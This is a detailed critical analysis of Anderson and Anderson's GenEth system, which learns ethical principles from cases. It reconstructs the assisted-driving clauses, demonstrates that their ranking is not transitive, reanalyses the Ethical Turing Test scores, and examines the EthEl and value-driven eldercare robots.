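In case 4, the driver is alone, cannot change lanes, and will be hit from behind if the car brakes hard. Taking control presumably means driving into the hay. The coding gives the rear collision a harm level of -2, the worst on the scale, but gives hitting a pedestrian in case 6 only -1. It is hard to see why hitting a pedestrian should count as less harmful, and this choice affects the final clauses of the principle.

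### From one clause to five

GenEth learns the same way MedEthEx did. It starts with a rule that covers every case, then raises minimums or adds clauses. Anderson and Anderson trace this process through the first four cases.

Case 1 introduces the duties of preventing collisions, staying in lane and respecting autonomy. Each duty's level lies between -1 and 1, so the differentials between two actions run from -2 to 2. Raising the minimum for autonomy to -1 excludes the negative case, whose autonomy differential is -2. The whole principle is now that one action is preferable to another unless it is worse on autonomy by two points.

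Case 2 breaks this rule, because taking control is right although it is two points worse on autonomy. Its reversal, leaving the drifting driver alone, satisfies the rule when it should not. The program therefore tightens the first clause and adds a second:

- the lane differential is at least -1 and the autonomy differential is at least -1, or
- the lane differential is at least 1.

Case 3 adds two duties, keeping to the speed limit and preventing harm, but the principle does not change because the case satisfies its first clause and the reversed case satisfies neither clause.

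Case 4 adds no duties but needs a wider scale. Levels for collisions and harm now run from -2 to 2, and their differentials from -4 to 4. The reversed case satisfies the first clause, so the program excludes it by adding a minimum harm differential of -3 to that clause. The program also needs a new clause to cover the case itself, and chooses one that requires a collision differential of at least 1. A harm differential of at least 1 would have worked equally well, since taking control is better on both duties and no negative case meets either minimum.

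The paper then gives the principle for all six cases without showing the remaining changes, but they are easy to reconstruct. Case 5 needs a clause about speed. That clause needs a minimum for harm, because otherwise the reversal of case 3 would satisfy it and the driver who is going to hospital would be stopped. Case 6 needs a clause about harm. The reversals of both cases satisfy the old autonomy clause, so that clause gets a minimum for speed and a higher minimum for harm. These are the five published clauses, with the cases that satisfy each.

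| Clause | Minimum differentials | Cases that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lane 1 | 2 |
| 2 | Collision 1 | 4 |
| 3 | Harm 1 | 3, 4, 6 |
| 4 | Speed 1, harm -1 | 5 |
| 5 | Lane -1, autonomy -1, speed -1, harm -1 | 1 |

The last column differs from the paper, which matches case 1 with clause 4 and case 5 with clause 5. Neither case satisfies its clause as listed. Clause 4 requires a speed differential of at least 1, and case 1 has 0. Clause 5 requires an autonomy differential of at least -1, and case 5 has -2. The paper evidently swaps the two clauses in either the list or the commentary. It also matches case 4 with clause 2 only, although case 4 satisfies clause 3 too.

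Clause 2, which is about collisions, is therefore unnecessary because the other four clauses cover all six cases and exclude their reversals.

The minimum for speed in clause 5 is also higher than the cases require. The published minimum is -1, but -3 would be enough to exclude the reversal of case 5, which has a speed differential of -4. The difference affects a driver who is slightly over the limit for no good reason. If mild speeding counts for one point each way, as in case 3, leaving this driver in control has the differentials 0, 0, 2, -2, 0, which fail clause 5 and every other clause. Taking control satisfies clause 4, so under the principle the car takes over. With a minimum of -3, leaving the driver in control would satisfy clause 5, and each action would then satisfy a clause against the other. None of the six verdicts concerns mild speeding without an excuse.

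The harm minimum of -1 in clause 5 depends on how case 6 codes harm. If hitting the pedestrian had counted as -2, like the rear collision, a minimum of -2 would have been enough to exclude the reversal of case 6. If taking control had also counted as 2, as it does in case 4, the earlier minimum of -3 would already have excluded the reversal.

In Anderson and Anderson's looser summary of the principle, staying in lane is important, the car should avoid collisions and harm to people, and it should prevent speeding unless the driver may be trying to save a life. They admit that so few cases cannot cover everything an assisted-driving system would face.

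### When two cases contradict each other

In the driving example, the ethicist supplies each new feature or wider range along with the case. GenEth also has a rule for detecting when one is needed. Suppose two cases have the same features to the same degree, but an action is right in one and the matching action is wrong in the other. No principle of this form can agree with both verdicts. Anderson and Anderson reason that if both verdicts are correct, the ethicist must have left out either a feature that only one case has or a difference in the degree of a feature they share. A missing feature requires a new duty, and a missing difference in degree requires a wider scale.

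Cases 3 and 5 can illustrate a contradiction, though the paper does not work through one. Suppose the ethicist had described both by autonomy and speed alone, on a scale from -1 to 1. In each case, taking control would have -1 for autonomy and +1 for speed, and leaving the driver in control would have the opposite values. Yet the driver going to hospital should keep control and the reckless one should lose it. The ethicist could answer that slowing the first car may harm the passenger, which would add the duty to prevent harm, or that the second driver is going much faster, which would widen the speed scale to run from -2 to 2. The published coding does both.

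The best idea in GenEth is to show the ethicist when two cases they judged differently have the same description so far. An ethicist who is confident about both verdicts may not know what separates the cases until they see this. The Andersons hope it will also help when ethicists disagree with each other, by showing whether they see different features, see the same features to different degrees, or weigh them differently.

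The rule is less useful for exposing a wrong verdict. An ethicist can always find some difference between two situations, and adding that difference as a feature removes the contradiction. The ethicist may instead decide that one of the verdicts was a mistake, but the program cannot suggest which.

It also matters what the ethicist counts as a feature. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, a survey of programs that reason about ethics, observe that researchers do not understand what makes an ethical feature suitable or whether some features fall under others. For example, staying in lane matters mainly because a car that leaves its lane may hit something or hurt somebody, and the example already has duties for both. Treating it as a third duty of the same kind produces clause 1, which makes one point of lane discipline enough to satisfy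 the principle regardless of the other four duties.

The program is supposed to infer whether there is a duty to maximise or minimise a feature. According to the paper, the duty is to maximise a feature that is present in the right action or absent from the wrong one, and to minimise it in the opposite situation. As stated, this rule cannot work in a real conflict, where at least one duty counts against the right action. In case 2, taking control is right although it overrides the driver, so the rule would create a duty to minimise respect for the driver's autonomy. The worked example avoids the problem because the Andersons decide at the start that all five features are worth maximising.

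### Does the principle put actions in order?

The dilemmas so far have two possible actions, so one comparison is enough to decide them. A robot usually has more than two, and the Andersons wanted it to rank them by the principle and carry out the highest-ranked one, as their eldercare robots later did. The 2014 paper states that a principle can define a transitive relation, which divides the actions into ranked groups of equally preferable actions. Anderson and Anderson (2015), in *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems*, repeat the claim with the same five driving clauses.

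The published driving principle is not transitive. Here are three actions, with duties in the same order as before:

- a = 0, 0, -1, 0, 0
- b = 1, -1, 0, 0, 0
- c = 0, 0, 1, 0, 0

| Comparison | Differentials | Clauses satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | -1, 1, -1, 0, 0 | 1, 5 |
| b over a | 1, -1, 1, 0, 0 | 2, 5 |
| b over c | 1, -1, -1, 0, 0 | 2, 5 |
| c over b | -1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 5 |
| c over a | 0, 0, 2, 0, 0 | 5 |
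| a over c | 0, 0, -2, 0, 0 | none |

Actions a and b each satisfy a clause against the other, so they tie, and b and c tie for the same reason. These ties can't mark groups of equally preferable actions, because a and c would then be in the same group, and c beats a. The differentials of c over a are those of case 1, so ranking a and c equally would contradict one of the six verdicts the program learned from.

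This is partly because clause 5 allows an action to be one point worse on autonomy, but not two. For example, if three actions differ only in autonomy, with levels of -1, 0 and 1, the first ties with the second and the second ties with the third, but the third beats the first.

Clauses 1, 2 and 3 are the other part of the cause. Each sets a minimum for one duty and puts almost no limit on the others. If one action is better on staying in lane and the other is better on preventing collisions, the first satisfies clause 1 and the second satisfies clause 2. Under these clauses, one action therefore strictly beats another (it satisfies a clause and the other does not) only if it is at least as good on collisions, lane and harm.

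Suppose a car can stay in its lane and hit a person, or leave its lane and spare the person. The first action satisfies clause 1 and the second satisfies clause 3, so they tie. The 2015 paper allows a system to choose any action in the top group because it considers them equally preferable, so the car could do either. But this tie arises because none of the six cases sets staying in lane against preventing harm. The principle does not distinguish a tie caused by missing evidence from a tie between two equally good actions, although the Andersons hold that a machine should not decide where ethicists have not agreed.

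The failure of transitivity also affects sorting, because sorting routines rely on transitivity to avoid comparing every pair. Suppose a routine receives the list a, b, c and swaps neighbours only when the later action strictly beats the earlier one. It finds two ties and leaves a at the top, although c beats a. If it receives the list c, b, a, it leaves c at the top. The robot's choice then depends on the order in which its programmer listed the actions.

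The robot could avoid this, though more slowly, by comparing every action with every other and keeping only those that no action strictly beats, here b and c. With the published clauses, at least one action always remains, because strict preferences cannot form a cycle. In a cycle, each winner would be at least as good as the loser on collisions, lane and harm, so all the actions would be equal on these three. Clause 4 would then rule out any loss on speed, so they would be equal on speed too. Each winner would therefore have to be two points ahead on autonomy, which is impossible all the way around a cycle. The 2015 paper's description of the ordering as a "partial order" is correct for the strict preferences, and only the claim about groups of equally preferable actions is false.

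Neither paper discusses examples like these. The Andersons attribute gaps in the driving principle to the small number of cases behind it, and say that presenting more is likely to refine it. More cases would help, but each one compares only two actions. An ethicist could enter a case in which the right action is one point better on autonomy and otherwise the same. The minimum for autonomy in clause 5 would then rise to 0, which would correctly order the three actions that differ only in autonomy. Actions a, b and c would still be a problem, because clauses 1 and 2 alone tie a with b and b with c. Fixing that would take further cases that set staying in lane against preventing collisions. The learning procedure checks only that the clauses cover the positive cases and exclude the negative ones, so it would not detect that three actions can't be ranked consistently.

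*Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, which the Andersons wrote with Beishui Liao, formally defines the sorting. On that paper's account, there is no ethical reason to choose between two actions that each satisfy a clause against the other. The comparisons above treat ties the same way. The paper also gives a proof that sorting selects exactly the actions that a formal model of argument would justify. One step of the proof assumes that the first action in a sorted list beats or ties with every other, which is false for the list a, b, c under the driving principle.

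### Why not another kind of learning?

Anderson and Anderson used ILP for three reasons. It can express relations between duties that a weighted sum cannot, its output can explain a decision, and it suits problems with few examples, which matters because ethicists must agree on every example. They compared ILP with three other methods.

A support vector machine finds a boundary, possibly a complicated one, between two classes of examples. The Andersons object that it explains next to nothing. Other programs can extract rules from it, but the rules may overlap or leave gaps, or the extraction may require setting aside some training cases, a serious loss when there are only six. The driving clauses leave no gaps, since in any pair of actions at least one satisfies a clause against the other, but they do overlap, which causes the ties above.

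A decision tree classifies an example through a series of questions, and a program can turn its branches into rules. The Andersons tried this on the driving cases and report that the resulting rule was harder to read and covered fewer cases outside the training set. Covering more cases is an advantage only if the additional verdicts are right. Clause 1 covers many cases outside the training set, including the one in which the car stays in its lane and hits a person.

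Case-based reasoning handles a new problem by finding similar old ones. Bruce McLaren's program for engineering ethics, for example, predicts which stored principles and cases bear on a new dilemma but does not judge the dilemma. The Andersons rejected case-based reasoning because it does not produce a general rule stating how the duties relate. This is a fair reason given their aim, but a car that compared the pedestrian with the drifting driver in case 2 might have detected how little the two situations have in common.

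The argument against weights is weaker here than it was for MedEthEx. The 2014 paper refers back to the earlier proof that fixed weights cannot represent the relations between duties, but that proof concerned the medical cases. Weights of 3 for preventing harm, 2 each for collisions and lane, and 1 each for autonomy and speed reproduce all six driving verdicts, with the right action scoring higher by 2, 2, 6, 12, 2 and 4 points respectively. A weighted sum gives each action a single total, so its ranking is always transitive and a developer would not need to worry about sorting. With these weights, the car leaves its lane to spare the person. However, the six cases do not determine the weights. Raising the weight for staying in lane from 2 to 4 would fit them just as well but make the car stay in its lane, so a developer who used weights would also need more cases.

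Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit, in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, compare GenEth with their own method for learning weights. They call GenEth's representation flat because every feature is of the same kind. In their model, some facts are reasons for or against an action, while others only strengthen, weaken or cancel a reason. They also object that GenEth usually has only five levels for each duty, whereas their weights can be as fine as the user wants. They concede that GenEth has the advantage of producing principles in a logical language, which their method cannot do by itself.

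Their method also tolerates bad data, whereas an ethicist who uses GenEth has to remove inconsistencies before it can learn. Alcaraz and colleagues gave each training case up to a 40 per cent chance of having its correct answers replaced at random, and their program still got about nine in ten new cases right. But the cases were artificial and built with the same kind of structure that the program assumes, so the result may not apply to real ethicists. GenEth's intolerance of inconsistency is partly deliberate, because it uses contradictions to detect missing features. However, it cannot distinguish a missing feature from a careless label, and careless labels are bound to occur with many ethicists and many cases.

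Because the clauses are readable, designers can also trace a machine's decision to the clause that produced it and then to the training cases behind that clause, which support the decision by analogy. The Andersons value this highly. If the car takes over from a driver who keeps drifting out of the lane, the deciding clause is clause 1 and the supporting case is case 2, on which ethicists agreed. Dennis and Fisher describe GenEth as able to report how two options compared on each feature and cite the part of the principle that settled the choice.

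This works well when the new situation resembles the old one. But a clause can also cover situations very different from the case that produced it, and then the case is a poor justification. If the car stayed in its lane and hit a person, its explanation would also cite clause 1 and case 2, in which a driver wanders across an empty road. A person reading that explanation would see at once that the analogy fails, which a support vector machine would not let them do. The car has no test for whether an analogy is close enough. In their later paper with Liao, the Andersons list a formal account of how a principle relates to its training cases as future work.

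## The Ethical Turing Test of GenEth's principles

A clause can be readable and still give the wrong answer, so Anderson and Anderson also compared GenEth's answers with those of ethicists, in what they called an Ethical Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a machine counts as intelligent if a questioner can't tell its written answers from a person's. In the Andersons' version, an ethicist and the machine instead choose actions in the same dilemmas, and the machine passes if "a significant number" of its answers match the ethicist's. The Andersons do not say how many that is.

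Anderson and Anderson had first planned a different test. In *Machine Ethics* (2007), they proposed a comparative moral Turing test, an idea that goes back to the philosopher Colin Allen and his colleagues. According to CogSci Summaries, a website that condenses cognitive science papers, an evaluator in this test compares the morality of people's decisions with that of the machine's. A machine could do better than the people in this test, but not in the Ethical Turing Test, where the ethicists' answers are the standard.

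### 28 dilemmas and five ethicists

The test had 28 questions, drawn from all four domains in which the Andersons had used GenEth. Their paper describes "28 multiple-choice questions in each of the four domains", which would make 112 questions and 560 answers from five ethicists. But it counts only 140 answers, which is 28 times five, and later refers to "all 28 dilemmas".

About 60 per cent of the test's dilemmas were training cases. The paper's chart of the results marks 17 as training cases: four on medication reminding, four on treatment reconsideration (the refused treatment described earlier), three on search and rescue, and six on driving. The other 11 dilemmas were new.

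One of the five ethicists was the project ethicist, Susan Leigh Anderson. The paper does not explain how the team chose the other four.

| Ethicist | Disagreements with GenEth | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Project ethicist | 0 of 28 | 100% |
| Second | 3 of 28 | 89% |
| Third | 3 of 28 | 89% |
| Fourth | 4 of 28 | 86% |
| Fifth | 7 of 28 | 75% |
| All five | 17 of 140 | 88% |
| Without the project ethicist | 17 of 112 | 85% |

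The paper calls two different people "Ethicist 3", but the five scores add up to its reported total of 123 matching answers.

Anderson and Anderson expected the project ethicist to agree on the training cases, and they found her agreement on the new ones reassuring. That agreement suggests that the principles extend her judgments consistently, but it is weak evidence that the principles are right, since GenEth learned from verdicts that she had supplied or confirmed. The 85 per cent figure is more useful. The paper gives no baseline for it, but each dilemma has two possible actions, so tossing a coin would match the ethicists' answers about half the time.

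### The dilemmas that split the outside ethicists

All five ethicists agreed with GenEth on 17 of the 28 dilemmas, and a majority agreed with it on the other 11. The Andersons conclude that there was a consensus on all 28.

Their totals show how narrow some of the majorities were. A minority of five people is one or two, so each of the 11 disputed dilemmas had one or two dissenters. One dissenter in each would account for 11 of the 17 disagreements. The remaining six must be second dissenters, so six dilemmas had two and five had one. The project ethicist never dissented, which gives this breakdown:

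| Number of dilemmas | All five ethicists (for GenEth–against) | The four outside ethicists |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 5–0 | 4–0 |
| 5 | 4–1 | 3–1 |
| 6 | 3–2 | 2–2 |

In six of the 28 dilemmas, GenEth had a majority only because the project ethicist voted. A 3–2 vote is hardly a consensus, and by the Andersons' own rule against letting machines decide where ethicists disagree, GenEth should probably have declined to answer those six. The 2014 paper suggests attaching a degree of certainty to each clause according to the size of the majority behind its training cases, which would help.

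If each question offered just the two actions, no set of 28 answers could have matched the outside ethicists more often than GenEth's did. The best answer to a unanimous dilemma agrees with all four of them, the best answer to a 3–1 dilemma agrees with three, and either answer to a 2–2 dilemma agrees with two. The maximum over all the dilemmas is therefore 68 + 15 + 12 = 95, which is what GenEth scored. The outside ethicists also agreed with each other less often than with GenEth. Four people form six pairs, which makes 168 comparisons over 28 dilemmas, and the two members of a pair gave the same answer in 129 of them, or 77 per cent.

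But the opposite answer would have scored just as well in each of the six evenly split dilemmas, so all 64 ways of answering those six give a score of 95. Only the project ethicist's votes favour GenEth's answers over the other 63 combinations.

### How did it do on the new dilemmas?

Agreement on the training cases mostly shows whether outside ethicists accept the labels. The 11 new dilemmas are a better test of the learned principles, but Anderson and Anderson don't report a separate agreement rate for them. The five ethicists gave 55 answers on these dilemmas, and between 38 (69 per cent) and all 55 matched GenEth's, depending on how many of the disagreements were on training cases. For the outside ethicists alone, the minimum is 27 of 44, or 61 per cent.

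The test had 11 disputed dilemmas and 11 new ones. If they were the same 11, that is the worst result for the learned principles. If not, an outside ethicist rejected at least one verdict that GenEth had learned from, which is also a problem because training cases should be ones ethicists agree on.

The paper quotes the two new driving questions, which differ a lot in how much they test. In one, a driver who is alone sees a hay bale in the lane and starts to brake. This is case 4 without the vehicle close behind. If braking is enough to avoid the bale, taking control and leaving the driver in control differ only in respect for the driver's autonomy. The differentials are then 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, the same as in case 1, so GenEth had already learned the answer, although the question was new to the ethicists.

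No training case settles the other question, "The driver is mildly exceeding the speed limit". If speed is coded as in case 3, the published principle makes the car take over, which would surprise many drivers. If the two actions differ by only one point on speed, each action satisfies a clause of the principle against the other, so the principle gives no single answer. The paper reports neither the levels used nor GenEth's answer, but at least three of the five ethicists gave the same answer as GenEth.

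### What a matching answer proves

The ethicists read a sentence in English, while GenEth received a list of levels that somebody had assigned. A disagreement can therefore come from the principle's clauses, the levels or the sentence. An ethicist who reads about mild speeding has to imagine the road, the traffic and the driver's reasons, and two ethicists may imagine them differently.

Anderson and Anderson believe they could raise the score by rewording the questions to make the ethical features involved clearer. This would remove some misunderstandings, but it would also signal to the ethicists which considerations to weigh. If GenEth had missed an important feature, questions written around the features it uses would be less likely to reveal the omission.

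Arnold and Scheutz (2016), in *Against the moral Turing test*, reject tests of this kind. They argue that a test based on imitation is vulnerable to deception, can pass a system whose reasoning is inadequate, and can allow moral performance below what the system is capable of. They propose verification instead, in which designers build the system to make decisions from explicitly represented norms through a transparent process, so that people can establish how it will behave before they rely on it.

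The objection about deception is weak against the Ethical Turing Test, because no one in it tries to pass for human. The objection about performance is stronger, because a machine would lose a point for finding a better answer than the ethicists did.

The most serious objection is about reasoning, because a program that stored GenEth's 28 answers would also score 123 out of 140. The test also had no driving question in which the car had to choose between staying in its lane and sparing a person, the choice on which the driving principle fails worst.

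A later experiment shows that a system can get high ratings without any visible rule. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 US adults rate moral evaluations written by people and by the AI language model GPT-4, without telling them which was which. The adults rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every dimension, including trustworthiness. These ratings do not show how GPT-4 arrived at its evaluations, and it has no list of clauses that a reader could consult.

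Anderson and Anderson's best defence is that GenEth's principles are explicit. They argued in 2015, a year before Arnold and Scheutz published their criticism, that explicit principles record the ethicists' consensus in an "auditable" form. GenEth therefore already meets a large part of what Arnold and Scheutz ask for, because anyone who distrusts the 88 per cent result can read the clauses and look for problems.

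The ranges in the driving example allow 9 × 5 × 5 × 9 × 9 = 18,225 combinations of differentials, and a computer can check them all against the five published clauses. The principle prefers one action outright in 5,230 of them. In the other 12,995, or 71 per cent, each action satisfies a clause against the other, so the result is a tie. Many of these combinations would never occur on a road, and a few are ties between equally good actions. Still, the test used only 28 dilemmas that GenEth could answer, so it could not show how often GenEth fails to give an answer.

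Before a designer can verify the clauses, somebody must decide what they ought to do. The requirement that sparing a person should take priority over staying in lane is a moral judgment. A proof that a car meets this requirement doesn't show that the requirement is right. To justify it, the designer has to go back to people's judgments about cases, and the Ethical Turing Test is one way of collecting them. The Andersons' project needed both verification and a check against such judgments, but they reported only the comparison with ethicists.

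### Trouble in the medical domain

The ethicists disagreed most about treatment reconsideration. Anderson and Anderson argue that people are least likely to let a machine act in this domain because it is so ethically sensitive. They say agreement was particularly clear in the other three domains, where autonomous machines are more likely to work, but they give no figures by domain.

This is reasonable as a point about machines that act alone, but the team had started with medicine partly because they expected agreement there. In an interview seven years after the test, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Leigh Anderson still described medicine as presenting a type of dilemma "where the ethics is clear", but the outside ethicists' answers do not support that.

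The ethicists may have disagreed about the patients more than about the duties. Most verdicts in this dilemma depend on whether the refusal is fully autonomous, which a short description can leave unclear. The Andersons designed GenEth to show ethicists where their disagreements lie, and the 11 disputed dilemmas would have suited this purpose, but the paper reports no attempt to run the dissenters' answers through the program.

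Assisted driving is also less clearly uncontroversial than the defence suggests. Case 6 is a matter of life and death, since a person is in front of the car and the driver has not braked. In the 2021 interview, Susan Leigh Anderson says that until recently she and Michael Anderson had opposed letting machines act autonomously where life-and-death decisions arise, partly because even ethicists disagree about them. She had come to accept driverless cars that follow rules chosen by a majority of the public, because she thought they would cause fewer deaths than human drivers.

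## Eldercare robots that act on a learned principle

The Andersons also built eldercare machines that act on a learned rule. The first was EthEl, short for "ethical eldercare", which they described in 2007. It reminds patients to take their medication, and the Andersons later demonstrated its rule on Nao, a small humanoid robot. They built the other machine, which they call a value-driven agent, with Vincent Berenz of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. It chooses among six actions, including charging its own battery.

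### EthEl: waiting, reminding and notifying

When a patient is due to take medicine, EthEl must decide when to remind him and, if he delays or refuses, when to notify the overseer, usually a doctor. Reminding and notifying both interfere with his freedom to decide, but waiting may harm his health. The Andersons saw the same conflict between the same three duties as in the refused treatment, so they reused the rule that MedEthEx had learned, with notifying the overseer in place of trying again to change the patient's mind. They presented the system at a symposium on AI in eldercare (Anderson and Anderson, 2008, *ETHEL*).

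The overseer enters five things for each medicine:

- the time when the patient should take it;
- the greatest harm that could follow if he doesn't (none, some or considerable);
- the number of hours until that harm is complete;
- the greatest benefit he can expect from it;
- the number of hours until he has lost that benefit.

EthEl uses these entries to calculate how fast the duty levels should change. As the hours pass without the medicine, it raises the levels of reminding on the duties to prevent harm and do good, and lowers the levels of not reminding. If the patient disregards a reminder, EthEl starts adjusting the levels of notifying and not notifying the overseer in the same way. It reminds the patient, or notifies the overseer, once the rule ranks that action above its alternative.

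As an example with invented numbers, suppose an antibiotic is due at noon. Missing it will cause considerable harm (level 2) and some loss of benefit (level 1) within five hours. The simplest assumption is that the levels change linearly, so harm rises by 0.4 an hour and lost benefit by 0.2. The levels for reminding rise as fast as those for waiting fall, so the differentials grow twice as fast, by 0.8 and 0.4 an hour. The autonomy levels are MedEthEx's for a doubtful refusal, +1 for leaving the patient alone and -1 for interfering. The table lists the differentials for interfering, in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

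| Time | Choice | Differentials | Clause that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noon | Remind or wait | 0, 0, -2 | 2, for waiting | Wait |
| 1 pm | Remind or wait | 0.8, 0.4, -2 | 2, for waiting | Wait |
| 2 pm | Remind or wait | 1.6, 0.8, -2 | 3, for reminding | Remind; he says "later" |
| 3 pm | Notify or not | 0.8, 0.4, -2 | 2, for not notifying | Don't notify |
| 4 pm | Notify or not | 1.6, 0.8, -2 | 3, for notifying | Notify |

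Clause 3 favours interfering when it is at least one point better on preventing harm and at most two points worse on autonomy. Clause 2 favours leaving the patient alone while little is at stake. The example starts a new count for notifying the doctor at 2 pm, when the patient puts the reminder off. If the count continued from the harm already at stake, the robot would message the doctor as soon as the patient first said "later".

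The timing depends on the minimum of 1 in clause 3, which nobody chose for this purpose. In MedEthEx, every harm differential was 0, 2 or 4 points in size, so any minimum above 0 and up to 2 would have given the same 18 verdicts. When levels rise by the hour, however, a minimum of 2 would put the first reminder at 2.30 pm and the message to the doctor at 5 pm, when the harm is already complete. A minimum just above 0 would put both within minutes of noon.

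The same assumptions give a timetable for any medicine, with times given as fractions of the hours the overseer enters. The times in the table apply when harm and lost benefit take equally long.

| Greatest harm | Greatest benefit | First reminder | Message to the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None or some | Never | Never |
| None | Considerable | After three quarters of the time | After one and a half times the time |
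| Some | Any | After half the time | When the time is up |
| Considerable | Any | After a quarter of the time | After half the time |

The first two rows show a problem for a reminder system. A patient whose medicine would make him somewhat more comfortable is never reminded to take it, and when the medicine offers a considerable benefit, the overseer is notified only after that benefit has been lost. The Andersons can't have wanted the first result, because the EthEl robot they imagined in 2015 reminded a resident about a medicine meant to make him more comfortable. The problem comes from reusing a rule about refusals. All the MedEthEx patients had refused treatment, whereas a patient who has forgotten his tablet hasn't refused anything and may be glad of the reminder.

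### The question EthEl doesn't ask

None of the five entries concerns the patient's reasons, although MedEthEx's advice usually depends on whether the refusal is fully autonomous. The Andersons described the robot for a general audience in *Robot Be Good*, a 2010 *Scientific American* article, and their rule there omits that condition. Under this rule, a robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever not doing so would fail to prevent harm or severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. The article assumes the patient is a competent adult.

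So EthEl would remind the religious patient who refuses an antibiotic and then message his doctor, whereas MedEthEx would have the doctor accept his decision. Under the original clauses, if waiting scored +2 on autonomy, as accepting a fully autonomous refusal does in MedEthEx, it would always be three points ahead on that duty. Clause 1 would then always favour waiting, and EthEl would never remind anyone. The rule can produce reminders only if EthEl treats every patient's reluctance as possibly not fully autonomous.

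Notifying the doctor is a mild step, and the doctor can ask the patient why he refused. But the robot could also ask him. Dennis and Fisher point out that a machine may have to find out what people want, and how strongly, before it can tell whether interfering is right. Their example is a home-support robot that checks whether a smoker knows the risks and, if he does, lets him smoke undisturbed. EthEl could similarly ask about the refusal before the second reminder and use the answer to set the autonomy level.

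### On a Nao robot

The Andersons programmed the rule into Nao, a robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics. According to Scientific American, Nao could find a patient and walk to him, bring him his medicine, talk with him in ordinary language and e-mail the overseer. The overseer entered the same information as before, and the robot's levels on the three duties changed over time in the same way. The Andersons believed this was the first robot to use an ethical principle to determine its actions.

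The Andersons acknowledged that the robot had few options. It could keep reminding the patient, time its reminders or accept that the patient would not take the medicine. In the same article, they describe an imaginary day in the life of a more capable EthEl, which offers residents drinks, carries messages, finds a nurse for someone in distress and goes back to its corner to charge. They noted that such a robot would need a more complicated principle. In their 2015 paper, they call the Nao version an implementation "at a prototype level".

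The Andersons also placed EthEl in the philosopher Jim Moor's classification of ethical machines. An explicit ethical agent works out the best action in a dilemma from an ethical principle, whereas other machines behave well because a programmer followed a principle while writing the code. The Andersons held that EthEl minimally meets the definition of an explicit ethical agent in its narrow domain. This seems fair for the choice between reminding and waiting, which the program derives from the clauses. It is less clear for the levels that the clauses work on, because the programmers decided how to turn a doctor's entries into numbers.

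### Sorting six actions by seven duties

The fuller robot needed a way to choose between actions as different as charging its battery and fetching a nurse. Anderson and Anderson call their method the case-supported principle-based behaviour paradigm. The robot chooses each action by ranking everything it could do according to a principle drawn from cases on which ethicists agree. They argue that even ordinary choices have an ethical side, since staying fully awake, for example, uses energy and shortens the machine's life. A rule that only forbids actions could stop a robot from hurting people but would never make it help anyone, so they wanted the principle to choose the action as well as rule out bad ones.

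The robot has ten perceptions, each either true or false: low battery, fully charged, medication reminder time, reminded, refused medication, no interaction, persistent immobility, engaged, warned and ignored warning. They come from the overseer's instructions and the robot's sensors. The six actions are:

- charge: recharge the battery until it is full enough;
- remind: tell the patient that a medicine is due, fetch it and bring it;
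- engage: approach a patient who has not moved for some time;
- warn: tell a patient who refuses or does not respond that the robot will notify an overseer;
- notify: contact the overseer if the warning has no effect;
- seek task: go to a position where people can give the robot something to do.

A decision tree uses the robot's perceptions to assign each of the six actions a level on seven duties: honouring commitments, staying ready for work, minimising harm to the patient, maximising good to the patient, minimising non-interaction, respecting autonomy and preventing persistent immobility. According to *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, a learning program built the tree from examples that the project ethicist supplied, each pairing a situation with a complete table of levels. The principle then uses the levels to sort the actions.

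The team reported that the robot could make the whole decision about ten times a second. Once it has chosen a goal, such as reminding, ordinary robotics software turns that goal into movements. The paradigm does not treat these movements as ethically significant. This division of labour is convenient, but a robot walking towards a frail person may do more harm by its speed than by its choice of goal.

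The principle has ten clauses. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* takes them from *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) and lists them in a table as minimum differentials. "Any" in the table means a minimum so low that it excludes nothing.

| Clause | Commitments | Readiness | Harm | Good | Non-interaction | Autonomy | Immobility |
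|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -1 | any | any | -2 | any | any | 2 |
| 2 | -1 | any | any | -2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | -3 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | -3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | -1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | -3 | 0 | -1 | 1 | -1 | 0 |
| 7 | -1 | any | 1 | -2 | any | any | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | -3 | 0 | -2 | any | any | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 0 | -2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | -1 | any | 1 | -1 | any | any | -1 |

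The project ethicist developed the duties with GenEth, but the paper that prints the clauses does not give the number of training cases. If the program added a clause only to cover a case that the others missed, as it did for the driving principle, the ten clauses required at least ten cases. The principle also seems to have changed, since Dennis and Fisher count 13 regions in the 2016 version.

### Reminder time

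Anderson, Anderson and Berenz give the table of levels for the moment a reminder is due in their April 2017 slides, *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*. The rows list the duties in the same order as above.

| Duty | Charge | Remind | Engage | Warn | Notify | Seek task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitments | -1 | 1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 |
| Readiness | 1 | -1 | -1 | 0 | 0 | -1 |
| Harm | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
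| Good | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | -1 | 1 |
| Non-interaction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Autonomy | 0 | 0 | 0 | -1 | -2 | 0 |
| Immobility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On the slides, "remind" ranks first. The slides omit the clauses, but the ten clauses published later give the same result. The differentials below are the levels for reminding minus those for each other action.

| Remind compared with | Differentials | Clauses that favour reminding |
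|---|---|---|
| Charge | 2, -2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 8 |
| Engage | 2, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 8 |
| Warn | 2, -1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 3, 5, 8 |
| Notify | 2, -1, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0 | 3, 5, 8 |
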